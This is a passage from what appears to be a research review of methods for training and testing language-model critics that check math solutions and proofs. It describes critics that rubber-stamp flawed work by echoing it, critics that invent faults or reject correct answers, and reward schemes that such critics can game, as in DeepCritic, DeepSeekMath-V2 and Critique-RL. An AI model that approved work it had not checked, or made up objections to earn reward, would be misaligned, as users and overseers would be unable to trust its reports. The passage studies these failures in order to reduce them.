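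Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify on real papers, with stronger commercial models. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they examined, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after corrections. It also found mistakes in papers that were under review or already published in leading journals, and their authors revised them. It found another mistake, which people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed, in a draft of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years.

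Ordinary reading had missed these errors, so they are good evidence that the search can work on difficult mathematics. The case studies count only confirmed mistakes, not the objections experts had to dismiss, so they don't show how much work the method created for its readers.

### Checks that a program can run

A confident argument doesn't affect a program's check, but a program can only check what someone has written in a form it can run. The simplest such check is to recompute a solution's equations. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) tried this on grade-school problems solved by Llama-2-7B-chat, a small and weak model from 2023. In 67.1% of the wrong solutions, every equation was true, often because the model had misread the question or chosen the wrong plan.

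In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4, and multiplied the remaining 41 by 2 to get $82. The right answer is $18. Recomputing these equations only repeats the solution and doesn't reveal the mistake, because the arithmetic in each one is correct.

Hegde's test treats the solution as a program that should also work with other numbers. It replaces the numbers in the equations with variables, changes one quantity in the question and runs the program. With a price of $5, the solution above gives 5 × 41 = $205. The model then answers the changed question without seeing its earlier solution. Here it answered $450, which didn't match, so the test counted against the solution.

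The test could be run on 71.0% of the questions. Others had no number that could safely be changed, for example because the solution didn't use the number. Among 847 solutions, the test supported 16.4% of the wrong ones and rejected 45.5% of the right ones. Of the solutions that passed, 60.6% were correct, compared with 31.6% of all solutions. Failing was weaker evidence that a solution was wrong, because the model answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly. Janet would earn $45 at the higher price, so the model's second answer was wrong too.

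This procedure removes anchoring on the solution's text and usually takes only one extra call, but it doesn't catch an error the model repeats. If the model had multiplied the eggs by three again, it would have answered $205 and confirmed its own mistake. Hegde warns that the test would detect less in a model whose errors are more consistent, so the results may not carry over to stronger models. The test also requires numbers that can be changed, which rules out most proofs.

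Detecting more errors didn't improve the answers much in this case. Hegde had the model retry questions that a separate detector had flagged. If retries fix a share R of the wrong answers and spoil a share D of the right ones, replacing the flagged answers helps only when

share of flagged answers that are wrong > D / (R + D)

Retries corrected 12.3% of the flagged answers that were wrong, but changed 74.6% of the flagged answers that were right into wrong ones. At those rates, at least 85.9% of the flagged answers had to be wrong for the retries to help. The actual share was 87.6%, and the retries produced a net gain of only eight correct answers over 1,319 questions.

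*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check a solution against rules taken from the problem. Suppose a robot must cross a grid without entering cell (2, 3), but the proposed route goes through it. A model first reads only the problem and writes down the facts, the goal and the rules, including the forbidden cell. Another model call translates the proposed reasoning into a series of states that a program can follow. The program then tests the rule after every move and finds the violation.

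As in self-grounded verification, the model states what the solution must satisfy before seeing it. Zhong and colleagues worry that a model that had already read the route might omit a rule to make the route fit. A program also runs the calculations, while a language model judges inferences and rules that can't be written as code.

The rules can turn this into a test that distinguishes correct steps from wrong ones. In the shop example, a program that ran 120 − 20 would get 100, so the step would pass. The program would find the mistake only if the model had also written down the rule that the discount must equal 20% of the raised price.

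To test whether hiding the reasoning helps, Zhong and colleagues compared their method with one that extracted the rules and translated the reasoning in a single call. Both versions gave the solver feedback for up to five rounds. With the separate call, the solver got 27 of 30 competition problems right instead of 26, and its success rate on small robot-planning tasks rose from 88.4% to 94.7%. Its accuracy on puzzles about family relationships fell from 70.7% to 69.3%. The planning result is some evidence that seeing the reasoning biases how a model extracts the rules, but the other differences are too small to be strong evidence either way.

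On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, the checker approved 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. These rates are good for easy problems, but Zhong and colleagues don't report the rates for an ordinary critic using the same model.

Running the calculations in a program removes shared arithmetic mistakes, but not a shared misreading of the problem. If the model that extracts the rules misreads a discount, for example, in the same way the solver did, the program will enforce the wrong rule. Solutions with more steps also need more checks, and each round of feedback repeats the extraction and the translation into code.

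The method also helps less when little of the reasoning can be turned into code. The program handled 80.7% of the calculation checks on the competition problems but only 2.8% on the family puzzles. An aunt's brother may be a father or an uncle, and working out which mostly requires reading the story, so a language model had to do nearly all of those checks.

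## Can a model be trained to critique in depth?

Most of the procedures described so far leave the model unchanged and make it check solutions each time it runs. Training could teach the model to check by default, but good training data is scarce. People have labelled hundreds of thousands of solution steps as right or wrong, but they have rarely written out how to test one. So developers have a model write critiques and use the labels to decide which to keep, or they reward a critic whenever its verdict is right. In both cases, a critique can pass without really testing the solution.

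### DeepCritic's second critique

After noticing that critics echo solutions, Yang and colleagues developed DeepCritic, which uses both kinds of training. They started with PRM800K, a public set of math solutions in which people had labelled each step, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write all the critiques.

1. The model receives the problem and the full solution, but critiques only one named step and gives a verdict on it.
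2. The model then receives that first critique and writes a second one. It must either assess the step by a different method or look for faults in the first critique. It makes 16 attempts.
3. Yang and colleagues pick at random one attempt whose verdict matches the human label. They keep a solution only if every step has such a match.
4. The model merges the two critiques into one, as if it had written them in one go.
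5. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learns to imitate about 4,500 of these merged critiques, each covering a solution up to its first error. This further training on examples is called fine-tuning.
6. In reinforcement learning, the smaller model critiques more solutions. It gets a reward of 1 if it correctly names the first wrong step, or correctly finds none, and 0 otherwise.

The second critique is there because many first critiques only retraced the solution. In the solutions that passed the filter, the first critiques had marked 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps as correct and 738 of the 23,706 correct steps as wrong. The second critiques corrected all of these verdicts.

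That is weaker evidence that a second critique helps than it seems, because the filter used the labels to choose which attempt to keep. If a second critique corrected a mistaken verdict only one time in ten, at least one of 16 attempts would still correct it about 81% of the time, and the filter would keep that attempt.

The second critique also agreed with the first on about 95% of the steps, so the smaller model mostly learns from examples in which the second critique confirms the first. The prompt for merging includes an instruction to use "transitional, pausing, reflective, thinking words", so the model could learn to sound as if it were reconsidering without doing so. That would explain why the trained critic in the earlier example presented the same four divisions by 5 as a different perspective.

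### What DeepCritic gained

Yang and colleagues averaged F1 over six sets of labelled solutions, including the four parts of ProcessBench. The last two columns show results on Omni-MATH, the hardest of those four parts.

| Critic | Average F1 | Errors located | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.1 | 15.4% | 80.9% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 54.1 | 30.2% | 75.1% |
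| The same, after reinforcement learning | 67.1 | 48.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 39.2% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 33.9% | 75.5% |

Training nearly doubled the small model's F1, raising it above GPT-4o's. This version used 40,700 human-labelled solutions for reinforcement learning. Another version, which used 14,200 automatically labelled solutions, reached an F1 of 63.5.

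The last row of the table makes the gain harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size with no special critique training, came within four points of DeepCritic. When each critic took a majority vote over eight verdicts, the scores were 70.5 and 69.9. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 74.3 on ProcessBench for Qwen3-4B, a later reasoning model without any critique training, compared with DeepCritic's average of about 66 on the same benchmark.

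Much of DeepCritic's gain may therefore come from learning to reason at length before giving a verdict. One could test this by training the same base model to write long solutions to math problems and then evaluating it as a critic, but Yang and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also didn't train a version on the first critiques alone, so their results don't show how much the second critique contributed.

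The trained critic's feedback helped solvers. On MATH500, revising the solutions it rejected raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 74.0% to 77.2%. The critic also helped Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a solver ten times its size. That model fixed 35 of its 115 wrong solutions and got 10 correct ones wrong, so its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.0%.

Feedback from the DeepSeek reasoning model produced even higher accuracy, 80.0% and 83.4%, but Yang and colleagues treated these results separately. That critic often did not stop at the first error as instructed, but continued to the end and wrote out the correct answer, which the solver could then copy.

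DeepCritic can leak answers too. In the powers-of-2 example, it approved the false rule in step 3, worked out 2⁸ directly, wrote that the correct remainder was 1, not 3, and then rejected step 4. It found the error by re-solving the problem, and a solver reading the critique would have the answer without needing to understand what was wrong with the rule. Yang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

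Yang and colleagues never counted echoing critiques either, so their results don't show whether training made echoing rarer. A critic earns nothing for approving a wrong solution, but it earns the full reward for echoing an entire correct one, so the reward doesn't discourage echoing correct steps.

### Studying a correct solution first

A stronger model could write the training critiques. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) used GPT-5 to write the critiques in 5,056 examples, each of which alternates a small model's reasoning steps with critiques of those steps. This option isn't available for the strongest models, which have no better teacher. With SCRIT, Tang and colleagues instead had the model make its own training data and helped it by showing it a correct solution to the same problem.

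Their "contrastive critic" works in four stages. The model first analyzes the correct solution and lists the main concepts, crucial steps and likely pitfalls. It then critiques the other solution step by step until it finds an error, gives its verdict, and corrects the solution from the first wrong step onward. In half of the training examples, the solution being critiqued is correct, so the model is also trained on cases where two different solutions are both right.

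Tang and colleagues compared this with two other ways of making critiques. A direct critic receives only the problem and the solution. A bug-injection critic inserts an error into a correct solution and then critiques the result. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on up to 170,000 critiques of each kind.

| Source of the training critiques | Corrected answers that were right | F1 for locating errors |
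|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.0% | 37.8 |
| Direct critic | 55.1% | 38.7 |
| Bug-injection critic | 49.0% | unstable |
| Contrastive critic | 58.3% | 45.1 |

The F1 here is stricter than usual because the critic must also correct the solution, but looser because the step it identifies can be one away from the labelled step.

Training on direct critiques barely helped the model locate errors. Those critiques often agreed with the solution without examining it, so the model was learning from examples of the behavior that Tang and colleagues wanted to remove. The planted errors, such as confusing one variable with another, were too simple and repetitive. This fits earlier experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which models trained on planted errors often missed natural ones.

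Giving a critic the correct solution as a reference can also make it check the reasoning less carefully. This led to the critiques described earlier that approved every intermediate step and then rejected the last one. A critic that hasn't found the real mistake will usually repeat it in its corrected solution. Tang and colleagues therefore had the model review each corrected solution without the reference, and kept the critique only if this review found no error.

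About 51% of 665,000 critiques passed this filter. The pass rate was 92% for grade-school problems and 27% for olympiad problems. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 examples, training without the filter lowered F1 from 40.2 to 37.2.

One weakness of the filter is that it uses the same direct critic that tends to approve bad work. It also checks only the correction, so a poorly reasoned critique can pass if the model copies a good correction from the reference. Some references were probably wrong too. When people checked 100 of the answers Tang and colleagues used to sort right solutions from wrong ones, about 85 were correct.

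The finished critic works without a reference, and its training text leaves out the notes on the correct solution, so it has to imitate critiques that relied on those notes without seeing them. The training helped most with other models' mistakes. The share of right corrections rose from 39.7% to 50.0% on deliberately wrong solutions, from 57.7% to 62.1% on an even mix of right and wrong solutions, and only from 61.7% to 62.9% on the model's own solutions.

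The small gain on the model's own solutions is what we would expect if the model makes the same errors when critiquing as when solving. But the set of deliberately wrong solutions is also the easiest to improve on, because it has no correct solutions that a critic could wrongly reject by objecting more often.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the score

Neither method checks during training whether a critic's stated objection is true. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, addressed this when they trained a critic for whole proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek in November 2025. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs of competition problems as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The critic read a proof, summarized its faults and predicted the score. Its reward was

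1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the experts' score and s′ is the critic's. The critic also had to follow a set format to receive anything.

This reward depends only on the score the critic gives. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because step 3 uses a false identity. A critic that gives it 0 but blames an invented fault in step 2 gets the same reward as one that finds the false identity. Reinforcement learning then makes both critiques more likely, so a critic could learn to recognize bad proofs by their general appearance and make up the reasons.

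Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to examine the critiques. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts provided its training data by grading critiques. The critic's new reward multiplied the old one by the meta-verifier's grade m, which ranges from 0 to 1:

(1 − |s′ − s|) × m

A critique that invents a fault now gets little reward even when its score is right. The validator in OSVerify does a similar job for one specific accusation. On held-out proofs, the average grade for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. A benchmark that counted only right verdicts would not have shown the apparent improvement in the stated reasons.

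The meta-verifier provided both the reward and the final grades, so part of the rise may come from the critic learning what that model accepts. Grades from experts would be better evidence.

Meta-verification also does less to prevent echoing than to prevent invented faults. An echo that approves a fundamentally flawed proof already earns 0 because its score is wrong. If the proof is sound, the echo reports no faults, so a check focused on reported faults finds little to reject. The critic's prompt is meant to address this by asking the critic to explain, for correct steps, why it first doubted them and why they are right after all. That may prompt a real test, but a model can also write a doubt it never investigates.

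In the same project, Shao and colleagues asked the model that wrote the proofs to assess them in the same response. It tended to call them correct even where the separate critic easily found flaws. They then trained it with a reward that weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the quality of the self-assessment at 0.24. A proof that scores zero can still earn the model up to 0.24 if it describes the faults accurately, but nothing if it claims the proof is correct.

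As the proofs became harder to judge, the system began labelling them itself. It critiqued each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported fault. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no valid fault was found, the proof received 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training and agreed well with expert judgement. But if every run misses an error, the proof is labelled 1 and the next critic is trained to approve the error. Adding more runs can't prevent this when they all miss the same error.

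The complete system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to experts who checked its proofs. It kept a pool of candidate proofs for each problem and stopped early only when one had passed 64 separate checks. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed them all, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. These results show that the critic is useful for finding good proofs among many, but Shao and colleagues don't give a false acceptance rate to compare with those of other critics.

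In July 2026, Kong and colleagues used a similar reward to train a critic for their benchmark of advanced proofs. Their meta-verifier, the same model that graded critiques in the benchmark, had an easier task because it was given an expert's analysis of each proof. They had about 2,000 such analyses, mostly of flawed proofs. To keep the critic from learning to reject everything, they had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as valid examples.

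The finished grader accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all approve it. It scored an F1 of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above GPT-5.5. The open model that Kong and colleagues started from had approved 61.3% of the invalid proofs in their main test. The two results come from different sets of proofs, and the 82.1 reflects both the training and the eight-approval rule. The grader was also trained on proofs for the benchmark's own problems, so it may do worse on unfamiliar problems.

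### Rewarding the repair

Another approach is to reward a critique for its effect on a solver's answer. If the solver reads the critique and fixes a wrong answer, the critique was presumably useful. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried three such rewards on a small Qwen2.5 model in *Critique-RL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The table shows the critic's reward for each possible effect.

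| Solver's answer before and after the critique | Final answer rewarded | Change rewarded | Repair rewarded most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards made critics too conservative. These critics encouraged the solver to keep its answer, so they spoiled fewer right answers but didn't repair many more wrong ones. The third reward made critics too aggressive. Under it, a critic loses only 0.2 for spoiling a right answer and gains 1 for repairing a wrong one, so it can spoil four right answers for every repair and still gain reward overall.

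In each case, the critic became better at judging either right or wrong solutions and worse at judging the other kind. The conservative critics presumably became worse at judging wrong solutions. This is more direct evidence that training can teach a critic to confirm solutions than the earlier studies provide, which looked at models trained to solve problems.

Xi and colleagues responded by splitting the training into two stages. The first rewards only correct verdicts. The second rewards correct revised answers as well as correct verdicts, and penalizes the critic for drifting too far from its first-stage behavior. The table shows results on competition math with a 3-billion-parameter model.

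| Critic | Right verdicts | Solver's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | none given | 36.9% |
| Fine-tuned only | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| After the first stage | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| After the second stage | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The first stage of training made verdicts much more accurate but barely improved the revised answers, so correctly rejecting a solution often didn't help the solver fix it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, full training raised the share of correct verdicts from 67.6% to 85.2% and the solver's accuracy after revision from 51.8% to 58.4%.

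Rewarding the repair has the weakness that Yang and colleagues ran into, because a critique that gives away the right answer gets the same reward as one that explains the error. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 600 critiques that had led to a repair, and it rated 93.3% of them as high quality. Since the sample included only successful critiques, this check couldn't measure how often the critic approved a wrong solution or objected to a sound one.

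Some of their other results suggest how critics behave on problems they weren't trained on. They paired 7-billion-parameter critics with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the solver on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions. The solver answered 21.4% of these correctly, so a critic that approved everything would have given the right verdict equally often. The fine-tuned critic was right 23.0% of the time, while critics from two earlier methods that reward only the effect on the solver's answers were right 21.4% and 21.1% of the time.

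On MATH-500, the solver was right 79.1% of the time, and the same three kinds of critic gave correct verdicts 79.4% to 80.6% of the time. Critics that approved nearly every answer would score about the same as the solver, though Xi and colleagues don't comment on the match. Critique-RL's critic did better on TheoremQA, where 46.6% of its verdicts were correct, but that figure implies it approved at least 41% of the wrong answers.

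### Learning when to change an answer

In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the model that receives criticism rather than a critic that examines steps. The model answers a science question, receives a message about its answer, and answers again. The message may challenge the answer, support it, or neutrally ask the model to check it, but contains no information about the right answer. Its tone is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is correct, and the model does best by checking its own work.

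The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Training with this reward raised the average accuracy of the second answer on three sets of science questions from 38.2% to 51.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.4% to 55.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. The larger model's first answers hardly improved, so nearly all of its gain came after the message.

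One question was how many carbon signals a certain cube-shaped molecule would show in a spectrum. The model first assumed too much symmetry and answered three. When asked to verify this, with no hint about where to look, it worked out that the eight carbons of the cube form four pairs, added one signal for the carbon of the two identical side groups, and correctly answered five.

When the reward counted only whether the second answer was right, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points between the first and second answers, compared with 4.2 when Xu and colleagues distinguished the four outcomes. The complete system gained 9.0 points. About 2.5 of these came from a separately trained model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final one.

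The complete system corrected about a quarter of the wrong first answers. It also abandoned about 10% of the right ones, up from 6% before training. The questions have fixed answers and most are multiple choice, so the model could have corrected an answer without finding the faulty step in its reasoning.

### Labels from a proof checker

Training a critic on long proofs requires a label for each step, and labels from people are expensive. In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to produce the labels. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean. It didn't see Lean's response, so it couldn't fix its mistakes. Lean then checked the steps in order. Steps before the first failure were labeled correct, and the failing step and all later steps were labeled incorrect.

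A sound step can fail in Lean because of a mistake in the code, so another model read the error message, tried once to repair the code, and classified the failure. Of the flawed proofs, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues kept only those whose failures the model classified as mathematical errors. This left 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 steps, all labelled automatically.

They used these to train Qwen3 models to read a proof in ordinary language, write out their reasoning and label every step. For a proof with an error, the reward was

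0.7 × R₊ × R₋ + 0.3 × v

Here R₊ is the share of correct steps that the critic labelled correct, R₋ is the share of incorrect steps that it labelled incorrect, and v is 1 if its overall verdict was right and 0 otherwise. A critic that approves every step of a flawed proof gets no reward, because R₋ and v are both 0. A critic that rejects every step has an R₊ of 0 and loses most of the reward, unless the proof goes wrong at the first step. The reward therefore discourages both strategies, but like DeepCritic's, it ignores the content of the reasoning.

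For comparison, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on PRM800K's human labels and another to solve math problems. They also tested current frontier models, which provided the recent scores that ProcessBench had lacked. In the table, the LeanPRM-Bench score is the share of proofs, from a held-out set of 200 of their own, in which the critic labelled every step correctly. The *Hard2Verify* score is the average of the critic's accuracy on right and on wrong solutions, and the ProcessBench score is the usual F1.

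| Critic | LeanPRM-Bench | *Hard2Verify* | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 |

Training Qwen3-4B to solve problems didn't help it judge solutions, while both kinds of critique training did. This partly answers the doubt about DeepCritic. Qwen3-4B was already a reasoning model, so learning to reason at length can't explain why it became a better critic.

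Learning the required format probably accounts for some of the improvement. The untrained model scored 37.1 on *Hard2Verify*, below the 50 that guessing would give, and the scoring program counted unreadable responses as wrong.

The gains also depended on the training data. Human labels for short solutions helped most on ProcessBench, which contains similar solutions, and Lean's labels helped most on long proofs. On ProcessBench, the 4-billion-parameter critic trained on PRM800K came within two points of Claude Fable 5.1, so that benchmark no longer separates strong critics well. On *Hard2Verify*, which still separates them, Claude Fable 5.1 was only prompted for the task, yet it scored 13 points higher than the critic trained on LeanPRM.

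Lean's labels are less reliable than they seem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine 30 failing steps from each of the two largest classes of supposed mathematical error, without showing it the labels. It judged 13 of the 30 steps in each class to be sound. The researchers think most of these were correct steps whose Lean versions had failed for technical reasons. A critic trained on such labels may learn to reject valid steps.

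The benchmark proofs come from the same process as the training data, so a critic can raise its score by reproducing that process's mistakes. All four frontier models tested disagreed with the benchmark's labels on the same 26 of the 200 proofs. Those models may share a weakness, or the labels may be wrong. The improvement on *Hard2Verify* is better evidence of a real gain, because people labelled its steps.

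## Do deeper critiques find more errors, or only raise more objections?

A critic can approve fewer wrong solutions by getting better at spotting errors or by rejecting more solutions, whether correct or not. Many of the methods described so far involve telling the critic to look for faults, which may lead it to invent some.

### Strictness and discrimination

Suppose a critic scores each solution by how suspicious it looks and rejects those above a threshold. Wrong solutions score higher on average, but some correct ones score high too. Lowering the threshold therefore rejects more wrong solutions, but also more correct ones. The table shows what this could look like for 100 wrong and 100 correct solutions.

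| Critic | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Chance that an approved solution is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 10 | 64% |
| Same critic, stricter threshold | 80 | 33 | 77% |
| Better discrimination, no extra false rejections | 80 | 10 | 82% |

Both changes cut false acceptance from 50% to 20%, so we can't distinguish them by that rate alone. Strictness still has some value because it makes an approval more trustworthy, but in this example the stricter critic rejects 23 more correct solutions.

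Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to language models that review other systems' work, measures discrimination separately from the threshold:

d′ = z(1 − f) − z(r)

Here f and r are the false acceptance and false rejection rates, and z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction x of the area to its left. The first two critics in the table both have a d′ of 1.28, and the third has a d′ of 2.12.

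Real critics can differ just as much. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested three open models on ProcessBench with long reasoning turned off. Ministral-3-14B rejected 97% of the wrong solutions and 69% of the correct ones, while Qwen3.6-27B rejected 91% of the wrong solutions and 18.5% of the correct ones. By the formula above, d′ is about 1.4 for Ministral and about 2.2 for Qwen, so Qwen is better at telling wrong solutions from correct ones even though it rejected fewer of the wrong ones.

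One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false rejections and judged 41 wrong, eight defensible on a stricter reading, and one a possible sign of a mistake in the benchmark. In one case, the critique accepted that 5 trees × 6 lemons a year × 10 years makes 300, but rejected the step because "the unit isolation is logically inconsistent".

The threshold is also easy to move. A prompt urging maximum strictness raised the false rejection rate of a third model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by 12 percentage points. In the main experiment, including a finished check and repair of a different problem in each critic's input lowered all three models' false rejection rates by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with similar input about an unrelated task. The models also caught slightly fewer errors, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri found no clear gain in discrimination, though their test could have missed a small one. The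 leniency was still useful for Ministral, because most of its false rejections had no basis.

Asking for a fuller critique can instead produce more false objections. Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite a study by Jin and Chen (2026) in which models misjudged correct code more often when prompts demanded explanations and fixes.

### An early version of the trade-off

OpenAI ran into this problem when it trained critics for code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to rate critiques of the altered code. The contractors judged whether each critique caught the bug, whether it missed anything serious, and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

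Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, as one would expect of a longer list, but also more likely to include invented problems. Similarly, models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. For each piece of code, they generated 28 candidate critiques and selected the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticized

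A larger λ favors longer critiques, which miss fewer errors but contain more false claims. The researchers could choose a balance between missed errors and false claims, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training other models.

Human editing improved the critiques more than adjusting λ did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints. Meta-verifiers and OSVerify's validator now do similar filtering with a model.

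### A reviewer that rejects right answers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured what happens after a reviewer rejects a solution. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same solutions: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. After each rejection, the solver read the critique and revised its solution once.

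| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Self-review caught the most errors but rejected 35% of the right answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each repair, compared with 2.3 for gpt-oss-20b. The two reviewers gave almost the same number of correct verdicts (75 and 78), so overall accuracy would barely distinguish them. Their d′ values are about 1.45 and 2.23, which suggests gpt-oss-20b was both more lenient and better at telling right from wrong. But one more false rejection would have lowered its d′ to 1.93.

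Some of the self-reviewer's objections were elaborate. On one problem about counting circles, the solver correctly answered 17. The reviewer brought up the nine-point circle, which passes through nine special points of a triangle, to argue that several of the circles must coincide, and the solver changed its answer to 7. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite fault of accepting wrong answers. In one case it fluently restated the solver's reasoning and approved an answer of 6 when the right answer was 133.

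Self-review wrongly rejected 18 correct answers, but the solver changed only three of them, all to wrong answers. It repeated its original answer in the other 15 cases. Tanveer concludes that the solver's tendency to keep its answers hid the reviewer's poor judgement. If the solver had changed all 18 to wrong answers, the final score would have been 43, lower than with no review.

The solver changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that self-review rejected, though, compared with only 3 of the 18 right ones. A solver that reworks a problem it got right will often reach the same answer again, so some cases where it seems to disregard the critique may be useful second checks. But 23 of the 32 changes to wrong answers produced another wrong answer.

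The experiment can't show whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it is more capable or because it comes from a different family. The reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which makes it harder to judge an argument fairly. 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were cut off and counted as approvals, so both of its rejection rates may be too low. The difference between the final scores of 58 and 64 could be chance (p = 0.238), but the difference in false rejections is much too large to be chance.

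### Rejecting after a single objection

Repeated checking can be used to make a critic stricter. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reject a proof if any one of several checks finds an error. A majority vote barely improved their critics, but the pessimistic rule needs only one check to catch an error.

The simplest way to deepen a critique is to have the model check the whole proof n times and reject it if any check finds an error. If the checks were independent, the false acceptance rate would fall from f to fⁿ, but the false rejection rate would rise from r to 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. GPT-5 mini had a false rejection rate of 7.7% on a sample of 300 competition proofs. At that rate, 12 independent checks would reject 62% of correct proofs.

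With 12 checks, GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 78 to 87, so it can't have rejected more than 23% of the correct proofs. Independent checks would have rejected many more, so the checks weren't independent, and the objections must have fallen repeatedly on the same proofs.

Huang and colleagues prefer a progressive version, in which the model reads the whole proof, then checks each half, then each quarter, with the full proof always in view. It stops as soon as it finds an error, so it skips the more detailed checks when a mistake is obvious. Three rounds take at most seven checks. This version reached an F1 of 85 with about 7,100 tokens per proof, compared with 35,700 for the 12 full readings and 3,000 for a single one.

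On the full set of 1,000 proofs, the progressive version reduced GPT-5 mini's false acceptance rate from about 34% to 18% but raised its false rejection rate from 8% to 15%. If 70% of proofs were correct, the chance that an approved proof is correct would rise from 86% to 92%. But d′, which measures how well the model separates correct proofs from incorrect ones, rises only from about 1.8 to 1.9, so if the benchmark's labels are right, most of the change comes from a stricter threshold. OSVerify avoids this ambiguity by comparing methods at a fixed false rejection rate.

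The method also improved a model's proofs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without checking, 17 when it revised its proofs after 12 full readings, and 22 with a progressive version. These are single attempts at six problems, and on one problem its score fell from 6 to 4 with both methods.

A rule that lets one objection block a proof is also vulnerable to technical errors. *Viva La Vida* (2026) traces a failure in a system for open problems to two rules combined: approval had to be unanimous, and an error in running a check counted against the proof. So a proof could be rejected even if no critic found a flaw in it.

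### Are the extra objections wrong?

Huang and colleagues read some of the proofs that their progressive method had rejected but the benchmark had marked correct. They judged whether each of the critics' objections identified a critical error, a minor error or no real error.

| Critic | Critical error | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
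| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Most of the objections raised by the small Qwen model and Ministral were baseless. The stronger models usually found a real problem, often a serious error that the benchmark's human markers had missed. Huang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark understates how much their method improves strong critics, but they were judging their own method, and the samples are small.

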